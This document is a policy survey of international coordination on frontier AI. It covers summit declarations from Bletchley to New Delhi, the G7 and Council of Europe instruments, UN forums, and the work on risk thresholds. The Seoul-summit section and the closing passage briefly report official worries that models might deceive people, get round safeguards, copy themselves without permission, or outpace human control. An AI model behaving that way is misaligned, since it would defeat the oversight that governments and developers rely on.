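# Intergovernmental coordination on frontier AI: summits, commitments, joint evaluation and their limits

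## What these bodies are for and how to judge them

Intergovernmental coordination on frontier AI is the effort of states to act together on the most capable AI systems. Governments began it in earnest in 2023 and pursue it through AI summits, the G7 group of wealthy democracies, a network of national testing institutes, several United Nations bodies, and direct talks between the United States and China. Most of what these bodies produce is voluntary. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of law and policy in the field, identifies only one binding international instrument.

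### Basic terms

Frontier AI refers to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence at the time. The safety pledges that companies made at the Seoul summit, archived in AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), use nearly the same definition. GPT-4 was at the frontier when OpenAI released it in March 2023. It scores about 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests. By the end of 2025, the leading models scored above 150. A rule for frontier models therefore covers a different set of systems each year, and a model can leave the set without becoming any less dangerous.

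A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains such models. Its home state is the one whose law and government have direct power over it. The Seoul text uses the country of headquarters, which makes the United States the home state of OpenAI and China that of Zhipu. Headquarters are a rough guide, though. Epoch lists models from Google DeepMind, a London laboratory inside an American company, under both the United States and the United Kingdom.

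A political commitment is a public promise by a state or company that no court or treaty body can enforce. In February 2026, for example, 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, adopted the New Delhi Declaration. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, described it as nonbinding and short on operational detail. A binding obligation is a duty under a treaty or domestic law, with legal consequences for breach. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a large frontier developer to write, implement and publish a safety framework, according to the bill summary on CalMatters, a California news site. The companies at Seoul had promised much the same thing, but a company that breaks that promise risks embarrassment rather than the penalty the statute carries.

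A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. For example, a company might commit to withholding any model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen until the model's safeguards withstand attack by outside testers. The level of ability that triggers extra precautions is called a capability threshold. Checking whether a model has reached one requires an evaluation, which is a structured test of what the model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. An evaluator might, for instance, place the model in a copy of a company's computer network and record how far it breaks in without human help.

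AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that evaluate advanced models. The American one opened as the AI Safety Institute and is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes that it still convenes its foreign counterparts in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network).

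### Where the developers and the computing power are

In Epoch's data, which run to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at only 2.7 percent, and counted 50 models from the United States and 30 from China (Caixin Global, 2026). These findings are compatible because a small difference in test scores can represent several months of work when models improve this quickly.

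Computing power is more lopsided. Developers need very large numbers of specialised chips to train and run models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, in an October 2026 update based partly on customs records, estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Nolan puts the two countries' joint share at roughly 90 percent. An older Epoch AI estimate, for May 2025, gives about the same total, with three-quarters in the United States and 15 percent in China. It measured the performance of chip clusters, so the two Epoch estimates do not form a trend.

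A third measure is ownership. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Google alone holds about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad and chips smuggled in despite American export controls. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips amounted to the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median estimate would raise China's share to between 8 and 9 percent of a world total of around 20 million H100-equivalents. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat their own figures for Chinese capacity as lower bounds because China's data are so opaque.

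This geography gives Washington and Beijing most of the direct leverage. A home state can pass laws that its developers must obey and enforce them in its own courts, while other governments mostly have to rely on requests. The American government also has leverage over hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power from cloud companies, most of it from a few large American ones, so a rule for data centres would affect the laboratories that use them. American firms design the most capable chips, and the government limits China's supply of them, a policy that Anthropic's *2028* (2026) treats as central to keeping the American lead. (Anthropic is a frontier developer and has an obvious interest in that lead.) China has its own chip maker, Huawei, but Epoch expects it to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

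Within the United States, individual states hold some of this leverage. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. A few other governments have narrower forms of leverage. The European Union can set conditions for selling in its market. Taiwan is home to TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI (2026), the university institute behind the AI Index. Neither has the direct authority over an American laboratory that the laboratory's home state has.

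### Why governments look beyond their own law

Even if two governments hold most of the power, one problem with each regulating only at home is that harm from a model does not stay in the country that built it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, people in any country can download and run the model. In Epoch AI data from January to May 2026, the best of these open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. That average covers general ability, and a particular dangerous skill might spread faster or slower. Still, a government that persuades its own developers to hold something back may gain only months unless other governments do the same.

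Developers also compete across borders, and so do the states behind them. A government that imposes delay or expense on its own companies has reason to fear that foreign rivals will gain ground. A common rule would ease that fear, because each side can accept restrictions more readily if the other accepts them too. But each side must then believe that the other is complying, which is why so much of the subject concerns verification, in which outsiders check that a party is doing what it promised.

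The last reason is a shortage of expertise. Testing a frontier model takes specialised staff, substantial computing power and, for the most important tests, the developer's cooperation. According to the Brookings paper, full national control over every layer of AI, from chips to models, is out of reach for most countries. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) says that the early summit hosts had a command of AI safety that later hosts may lack. A smaller state that wants to independently assess the models its citizens use will usually have to borrow or share the resources to do so. At Seoul, ten countries and the European Union, but not China, affirmed the importance of working together on the science of AI safety in a statement published by the UK government (2024).

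### The tasks of coordination

Coordination of this kind involves at least eight tasks, and different bodies take them on.

| Task | What it involves | Who mainly attempts it |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | States settle on shared aims and a shared description of the risks | The AI summits; the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
| Pledge | Companies promise particular safety practices | The AI summits; the G7, through its code of conduct for developers |
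| Check | Outsiders establish whether companies keep their promises | The OECD, a body of mostly wealthy economies, which collects companies' own reports on the G7 code |
| Share evidence | Scientists assemble a common account of capabilities and risks | The International AI Safety Report; the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
| Test | Institutes from several countries run agreed evaluations on the same models | The Network |
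| Gain access | Evaluators obtain a model before its public release | National AI safety institutes, by arrangement with each developer |
| Warn | One government alerts another to a serious event involving a model | Direct talks between governments, chiefly the United States and China |
| Limit | Parties fix a level of capability that calls for extra safeguards or a halt | No dedicated forum; companies set thresholds in their own safety frameworks |

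The summits appear more than once in the table because they serve several purposes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which uses nuclear institutions as models for AI, lists three: sharing evidence, giving states an occasion for announcements, and aligning domestic rules and company agreements. Meetings suit this work. The tasks listed further down require more from the parties. A developer that grants early access exposes commercial secrets, a government that reports an incident admits a failure, and anyone who accepts a limit may give up a capability that a rival keeps.

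### Output, conduct and effect

Signatures on a declaration are easy to count but give little evidence of what companies do afterwards. Assessments should separate three levels of achievement: output, where a text or body exists; conduct, where developers act as they promised; and effect, where they act differently because of the arrangement.

The scheme adapts one from research on environmental governance. *Conceptual framework for increasing legitimacy and trust of sustainability governance* summarises the original, in which outputs are things like regulations, reports and meetings, outcomes are changes in behaviour, and impacts are changes in the underlying problem. Kalfagianni and Young (2022), in *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA*, reviewed 147 articles and found that some authors judged a treaty by whether it solved the problem, while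 others used looser ideas of success. Impact is an awkward measure for frontier AI because several of the harms that most worry governments are rare or have not happened, so a year without them proves very little. Developers' behaviour is easier to observe, though it can still be a misleading measure.

Suppose a company has already decided to publish a safety framework in the autumn, and in the spring a government invites it to sign a pledge to publish one. The company signs, then publishes as planned. The arrangement has produced an output, the pledge, and the company's conduct is consistent with it. But this shows no effect, because the company would have published the same document on the same day without the pledge. The counterfactual test is whether a developer acted differently because of an arrangement, not merely in line with it. The pledge would pass this test if it had led the company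 to publish earlier, add a threshold missing from its draft, or delay a product to finish a test. Companies that never signed offer an imperfect comparison, because those already inclined to publish are the most likely to sign.

Researchers have studied this question in environmental regimes, the rules and institutions that states build around a treaty. Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011), in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, compared two large projects, one of which had experts code 23 regimes, usually with two experts for each component. The coders judged whether states had complied and, separately, how far the regime had caused them to. In 52 of the 80 instances where states met or exceeded the requirements, the coders judged that the regime had a large causal impact. In the other 28, about a third, its impact was not large. These are expert judgements about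 legally binding agreements between states, so the proportion does not carry over to voluntary promises by companies. But they are evidence against the view that international rules only ever record what states meant to do anyway.

Helm and Sprinz's *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* turned the same idea into a score by comparing actual policy both with what would have happened without the regime and with the best result the parties could have reached together.

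effectiveness = (actual result − result without the regime) ÷ (best collective result − result without the regime)

If ten developers ought to publish a safety framework and eight do so after signing a pledge, the compliance rate is 80 percent. If six of them would have published anyway, the pledge added two of a possible four frameworks, and the score is 0.5. If all eight would have published anyway, the score is zero, though the compliance rate is still 80 percent. Published frameworks are easy to count, but the score depends heavily on how many developers would have published anyway, which has to be estimated.

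Writers on AI governance move between these levels, sometimes without saying so. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines conduct, as its title indicates. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* goes much further and makes a claim about effect, that the summits moved governments and industries to act and strengthened the safety teams inside AI companies. Supporting that claim would take evidence such as a safety budget that grew because of a summit, or a release that a company postponed to keep a promise it had made there.

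A pledge may have had an effect even if no one can show it, because companies seldom publish what they would have done otherwise. A pledge that changes nothing in its first year may also matter in its third, when a company under commercial pressure wants to drop its framework but finds it hard to do so publicly. Later rules can also build on a pledge, as *The Future of the AI Summit Series* reports the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models did.

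## What the AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi agreed

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four AI summits, at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each host tried to get other governments to sign a common text. The texts are political commitments, so they are mainly useful as a record of which risks governments were willing to name together.

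| Summit | Chair | States that signed | Other signatories | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28, with New Zealand joining in 2024 | European Union | None of the states represented |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom | 27 (ministers' statement) | European Union | China, Brazil and Ireland, which had all signed at Bletchley |
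| Paris, February 2025 | France and India | 58 | European Union, African Union | The United States and the United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | 90 | European Union, International Fund for Agricultural Development | Nigeria and Türkiye, which had both signed at Bletchley and Seoul |

### Bletchley and Seoul

The first summit produced the strongest language on risk. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, states that "there is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. This includes harm from accidents, deliberate misuse and problems of control, where a system does not act as people intend. The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Both the United States and China signed, as did India, Brazil, Indonesia,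 Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

The declaration commits its signatories to very little. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies in response, while accepting that those policies might differ with national circumstances. They placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on developers, and encouraged them to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in total. The only commitment with a date was to meet again in 2024.

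Seoul produced two texts from states. On 21 May 2024 the leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted a short declaration, available from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), in which they called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". The next day ministers from a larger group adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which is the most detailed of all the summit texts on severe risk. (Companies made separate pledges at the same summit.)

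The ministers described two kinds of severe risk. A model might give meaningful help to non-state groups trying to develop or use chemical or biological weapons. A model might also evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers accepted that governments have a role in setting up frameworks to manage these risks, but only for frontier models that are "commercially or publicly available", which excludes models that developers keep for their own use. They planned to work out thresholds for severe risk in time for the next summit, in France.

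MLex (2024), a regulatory news service, reported that China had a delegation at the ministers' session but joined none of the agreements. One of the two governments with the most direct leverage over advanced AI therefore did not join the text that describes severe risk most precisely.

### Paris and New Delhi

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and invited far more countries. Over 100 took part, according to the French presidency's 11 February copy of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Business Standard (2025), an Indian newspaper, counted 58 countries, including China, among the signatories, plus the European Union and the African Union.

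The signatories set six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is open, ethical and safe; innovation without market concentration; good effects on work; environmental sustainability; and international cooperation. The full text, which the Council of the EU (2025) circulated to its member states just before the summit, also records that founding members launched a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest, and that participants welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. In the one short paragraph on safety, the signatories praised Bletchley and Seoul, noted the voluntary commitments from those meetings, and promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". The word "risk" occurs nowhere else in the text, which does not mention weapons, loss of control or catastrophe.

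A year later India organised its summit around seven themes, among them access to AI resources, skills, science and energy efficiency. The declaration refers to a voluntary initiative under most of these themes. For example, the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is a framework for widening access to basic AI resources, and the Trusted AI Commons is a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that countries can adapt. The signatories mostly "take note" of these initiatives, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without promising to act on them.

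The New Delhi text, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) publishes with the list of endorsers, does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety". It comes closest to Bletchley's concerns in a clause under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", on the value of "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects". The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi text, once in the Paris statement, and not at all in the Bletchley declaration or the Seoul ministers' statement, although the last two were no more binding.

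Reports of how many governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration differ because the list kept growing. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations on 21 February 2026. The public broadcaster's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave the same total of 88. *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), on the website of the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 89. Telangana Today's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) put the count at 91 by 24 February. The foreign ministry's list now has 92 entries: 90 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. It includes Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala, which are missing from the embassy's list. About 118 countries took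 part in the summit, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), so roughly three-quarters of them endorsed the text. The endorsers include Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and the United States and China.

### How a host makes a text

The host normally writes a draft, sends it to the other governments, and revises it until the ones whose signatures it most wants are willing to sign. Most of this happens well before any leader arrives.

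European Union papers show the timetable unusually clearly, because the European Commission needs the member states' approval before it can endorse a summit declaration for the Union. For New Delhi, that process had begun by 15 January 2026, the date of a Council document that the Austrian Parliament lists as *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026). On 10 February the Council's secretariat sent delegations a revised draft, the *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), with blanks for the number and names of the endorsing countries. Three days later it circulated the declaration (2026) again, as the text that the Commission was to endorse. Apart from the list of endorsers, the version that governments adopted on 19 February differs from the 10 February draft only in small corrections of grammar and spelling, so any bargaining over substance had finished at least nine days before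 adoption.

The Paris timetable was tighter. The member states opened a written vote on 5 February 2025, extended it twice, and finished at 7:09 pm the next day, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025). All of them voted in favour. Italy added a statement that it would decide later whether to join the public-interest platform, because there were too few details about it. This let Italy approve the whole text without committing to one of the few concrete projects in it.

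A government that strongly dislikes a sentence can threaten not to sign. The host then has to cut the sentence, soften it, or do without the signature. Specific sentences are the most likely to draw objections, since a number, a deadline or a named institution gives a government something to oppose, while few governments will refuse to support trustworthy AI. The available New Delhi draft was already a revision, so it does not show which government asked for what, but many phrases in the summit texts look like products of such bargaining. At Bletchley, for instance, the signatories agreed to cooperate "where appropriate" on common principles and to classify risks "based on national circumstances", phrases that let each government decide that a clause does not apply to it.

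Hosts sometimes keep a statement detailed and accept fewer signatories. The Seoul ministers' statement went ahead without China, although China's reasons for not signing may have had little to do with the wording.

### Why the United States and United Kingdom refused one text and endorsed the next

The United States had signed at Bletchley and Seoul under President Joe Biden, but by the Paris summit Donald Trump had been back in office for three weeks. Vice President JD Vance warned in a speech there that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The British government objected for different reasons. A spokesperson for the prime minister said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security.

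The New Delhi declaration contains much less for the Trump administration to dislike. The Paris signatories had backed two new UN bodies, a global dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel. They had also tied AI to the UN's development goals, human rights law, gender equality and the avoidance of market concentration. The Indian text omits all of this and instead includes respect for national sovereignty, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policy frameworks that "enable innovation". A government opposed to international regulation could endorse this without giving anything up. This explanation is inferred from the wording, and a wish for good relations with India may have mattered as much.

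Britain's signature is harder to explain. In 2025 it objected that the Paris statement said too little about national security, but the New Delhi statement says hardly more, with a single clause on "potential security aspects". Either British priorities had changed within a year or the reasons given in 2025 were incomplete. It would also have been awkward for Britain to refuse alone once the United States was signing again.

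### What became of the promise to set risk thresholds

Most summit promises are too vague for anyone to tell whether governments kept them. The Seoul promise on thresholds is an exception because it had a defined product and a deadline.

A risk threshold sets a limit on how likely a given harm may be. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Governments might set a similar limit on the chance that a model causes mass casualties. Or they might agree on capability thresholds, like those in companies' safety frameworks. A shared threshold is appealing because a developer could not escape it by moving to a more lenient country.

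In its press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the British government said countries at Seoul were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers' wording was weaker. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, but did not name anyone to write the proposals.

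The OECD did much of the follow-up. In a public consultation, *Seeking your views*, it asked among other things how useful thresholds based on computing power would be and what should happen to systems that exceed a threshold. It also ran an expert survey with academic partners, reported in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). Of the 379 experts invited in September and October 2024 to rate 98 statements, 166 took part. Participants broadly agreed that there should be several types of threshold, that outsiders should be able to verify them and governments to enforce them, and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone. They disagreed about how to justify any particular threshold, how many levels there should be, and what role to give the amount of computing power used in training. That measure is easy to check, but developers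 can game it and it is only a rough guide to danger.

Even the agreement may have been weaker than it looks, because Schuett and colleagues did not directly ask participants whether thresholds were a suitable tool. They acknowledge that the questionnaire may have implied that thresholds were suitable, though some participants questioned this anyway. They published the study in August 2025, six months after the deadline, as evidence for an ongoing policy discussion, and said that more research was needed.

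A satellite conference of the Paris summit held a two-hour session on thresholds on 7 February 2025. According to the programme, *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), the OECD and the UK's AI safety institute organised the session, and the speakers came from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the nuclear safety field. The EU's member states had approved the summit statement the evening before, so the experts could not easily have changed it.

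*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of the discussion on the OECD's AI policy site, explains why progress was slow. Frontier models are new and change constantly, and there is little data on past accidents from which to estimate probabilities. The models are also general-purpose, so no one can list in advance everything that might go wrong. Some participants objected that the nuclear industry was also young when people there first discussed thresholds. The meeting left open how to measure risk, how to build consensus, and what to do when a model crosses a threshold, questions that any proposal to ministers would have had to answer.

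Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contains thresholds or a new deadline for them. *AI risk thresholds*, a paper from the non-governmental Centre for Future Generations, had used the Seoul promise as a basis for its recommendations to the Paris summit, but the signatories there did not take up the subject.

Technical difficulty explains part of this, but not the silence, since governments that needed more time could have said so and set another date. After Seoul, no one was responsible for following up on the promise, and the next host had a different agenda.

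Some work on thresholds continued. By early 2025 several developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, had published their own, and participants at the Paris session noticed that these often covered the same dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. The EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice also use thresholds. However, these thresholds were set by individual companies and one jurisdiction, whereas the Seoul ministers had planned thresholds that governments would share.

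In November 2026, nine states and nine companies signed a text at a meeting in Paris outside the main summit series. The Dutch government published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and the French presidency as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and they named loss of control, which neither the 2025 Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration had done. The states included France, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. The United States and China did not sign, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did. Two and a half years after Seoul, even this smaller group did not set a shared threshold, though its framework might later include one.

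### Dilution or the price of a wider membership

Safety specialists tend to see a decline across the summit texts. Governments wrote of catastrophic harm in 2023 and described specific severe risks in 2024. In 2025 they mentioned risks to information, and in 2026 they did not use the word "risk". Models became much more capable over the same period, which made the dangers ministers had described at Seoul more realistic.

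Others think the early summits had the wrong emphasis. An article carried by eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, called the Paris summit a success that brought clarity to the debate by moving it from AI safety towards innovation and the public good. There is also a practical argument for this shift, since most countries have no frontier developer and cannot test a frontier model themselves. Their pressing concerns are whether they can afford AI, whether their people have the skills to use it, and whether it works in their languages. They have little reason to attend a summit that ignores those concerns. And if governments one day need rules that apply everywhere, for example on models that anyone can download, it will help if most countries have taken part from the start. The number of signatory states more than tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi.

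Wider membership cannot fully explain the loss of the passage on catastrophic harm, however. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India and Indonesia all signed it in 2023, in a declaration that also addressed the digital divide and help for developing countries. The Seoul ministers gave inclusivity a section next to the one on severe risk, so one text could cover both subjects when the hosts wanted it to. Of the 28 states that signed at Bletchley, 26 later endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so most of the governments that had accepted the strong wording were still taking part when it was dropped. The changes of host and of administration in Washington probably explain more than the arrival of some sixty new countries, though a longer list of signatories does make any precise sentence harder to keep.

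The effect of the weaker wording is less certain. The Seoul statement was the strongest of the series on safety, yet its most concrete promise was not fulfilled, so a New Delhi declaration with a paragraph on severe risk might have achieved no more. Still, a written promise gives critics something to hold a government to, as the thresholds case illustrates, and the New Delhi text contains almost nothing of that kind.

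Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Swissinfo (2026) reported that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, had made the offer to host at the New Delhi summit, and that the United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028. The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, to shape the programme. *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the meeting two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The second returns safety to the agenda, but it concerns how people use AI, whereas the Bletchley and Seoul texts also dealt with how companies develop it.

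## Choosing a forum: small groups, regional treaties and the United Nations

A government that wants an agreement on frontier AI has to decide where to negotiate it. The AI summits are one option, but each host sets a new agenda and no one is responsible for following up. Other forums have steadier memberships and procedures, but they differ in who must take part, how members make decisions, whether the result is binding, and how quickly they can reach it.

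A group without the United States has little influence over most frontier developers. If the United States joins but China does not, American companies and officials have a reason to hold back from commitments, because their closest competitor is outside the group.

Most of these forums work by consensus, so a text passes only if no member objects. The UN General Assembly can also adopt a resolution by majority vote, even over American or Chinese objections, but a resolution on a subject like this is only a recommendation.

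Legally binding agreements usually take longer to make. Leaders can issue a political commitment on the day they agree on it, but a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and many states need a vote in parliament to do so. Negotiators also bargain harder over a treaty's wording because a court may one day have to interpret it.

| Forum | Who is in the room | How it decides | Does the result bind? | Speed |
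|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima process | Seven wealthy democracies and the EU; the United States but not China | Consensus | No | Five months from launch to a code of conduct |
| Council of Europe convention | 46 member states, the EU and 11 other states took part in drafting; the United States but not China | Negotiated text, which each state then chooses whether to ratify | Yes, for states that ratify, once five have done so | About two years to draft, then ratification |
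| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states, with companies and researchers attending | Discussion, which the co-chairs summarise | No | Almost two years from the promise of a dialogue to its first meeting |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, as China proposed it in 2025 | Any state willing to join | Left open in the proposal | Depends on its founding charter | Depends on negotiations among founders |
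| G20, for the proposed Manchester Compact | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union; both the United States and China | Consensus | No | A year from proposal to leaders' summit |

### The G7's Hiroshima process

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023 and launched the Hiroshima AI Process at the leaders' summit that May. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, the leaders issued eleven guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. Under the code, developers should look for dangerous capabilities before and after release, partly by having testers attack their models. They should also report publicly on what a model can and cannot safely do, share information about incidents, protect model weights from theft, and help people recognise AI-generated content.

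Seven allied governments could agree on the code quickly, and it helped that its demands fall mostly on companies, with very few on governments. Following it is voluntary. The OECD later added a framework for companies to report on their own practices.

The G7 includes the country where most frontier developers are based, which makes it a capable group, but it excludes China and most of the world's population. In May 2024, Japan tried to widen the group's support by starting a Friends Group. About fifty governments joined, endorsing a text that the G7 had already finished.

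### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is the first international treaty on AI that can legally bind its parties. Ministers adopted it in May 2024. It opened for signature that September, when ten parties signed, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Canada, Japan and Switzerland signed in early 2025.

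A state that signs the convention expresses an intention, but its duties begin only with ratification. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. No signatory ratified it in the first year. A state outside the Council that took no part in the drafting, such as China, can join only if it is invited and the existing parties consent unanimously.

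Although the convention is binding, it gives parties discretion over how to regulate frontier developers. Parties must apply its rules to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, each party must declare whether it will apply the same obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. During the drafting, several governments, notably the United States, resisted automatic coverage of the private sector. The compromise kept them in the negotiation, but it allows two parties to place quite different duties on their developers.

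The convention also does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law. It mostly exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer's most capable model may therefore fall outside the rules while it is still in the laboratory, the point at which the Seoul ministers' language on severe risk also stopped.

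The remaining obligation is a general duty to identify, assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must also consider whether a moratorium or ban is needed for some uses of AI. They report to a conference of the parties, which has no power to fine a company or inspect a model. California's SB 53 is narrower but applies more directly to frontier developers.

### The UN Global Dialogue

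In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments promised a dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly set it up the following year and limited it to non-military uses of AI. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes a platform where all governments and other interested groups can share practices and discuss cooperation. The proposed themes include the social effects of AI, gaps in access, and safe, secure and trustworthy systems. The mandate gives participants no power to set rules for developers.

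Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. López called it the first UN platform for discussing AI governance, in interviews published as allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* (2026). Tammsaar said that frontier developers were basically concentrated in two countries, and that developing countries feared falling too far behind to catch up. The UN's scientific panel on AI presented its first report at the meeting.

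*Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (Zhang, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, described the outcome of the Geneva conference as a call for an inclusive and collaborative global system. Speakers wanted flexible rules, a narrower digital divide, protection for human rights, and a move from abstract ethics to implementation. Delegates did not negotiate an agreement, but António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set out conditions for "any future agreement", including that it should put safety first.

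By design, each session of the UN forum ends with a summary by the co-chairs, which records what people said without committing any government to it. After a second session in New York in 2027, the co-chairs are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. The likely result, three years after the Global Digital Compact, is an agreed list of priorities. However, a state with no developer and no testing institute can speak in this forum on the same terms as the United States, which it cannot do in the G7.

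### China's proposed organisation

At an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively headquartered in the city. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese experience and technology, particularly with developing countries. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published an AI plan that called for exporting American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

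The offer addresses the worry that Tammsaar described. A body that supplies affordable systems, computing power and training could gain members quickly, and China could in principle bring its developers' safety practices into it.

But members would have a say over those practices only if the charter obliged China to open its developers to outside checks, and Chinese officials presented the organisation mainly as a way to promote cooperation and development. The United States is also unlikely to place its own companies under a body that its main rival proposed and would host. The organisation could therefore bring many countries into AI governance while leaving out the country where most frontier developers are based.

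### Britain's attempt through the G20

The G20 is the only established small forum that includes both the United States and China. Andy Burnham, who became British prime minister in July 2026, told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that Britain would put AI at the centre of its 2027 G20 presidency and seek common global principles and standards (B.T., *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder*, 2026). Before the speech, he told reporters that Britain's ties to the EU, the United States and China, and the expertise of its AI Security Institute, could make it an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026).

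The plan became more urgent on 29 November, when the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They believed this was the current course but remained "highly uncertain". Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. They wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

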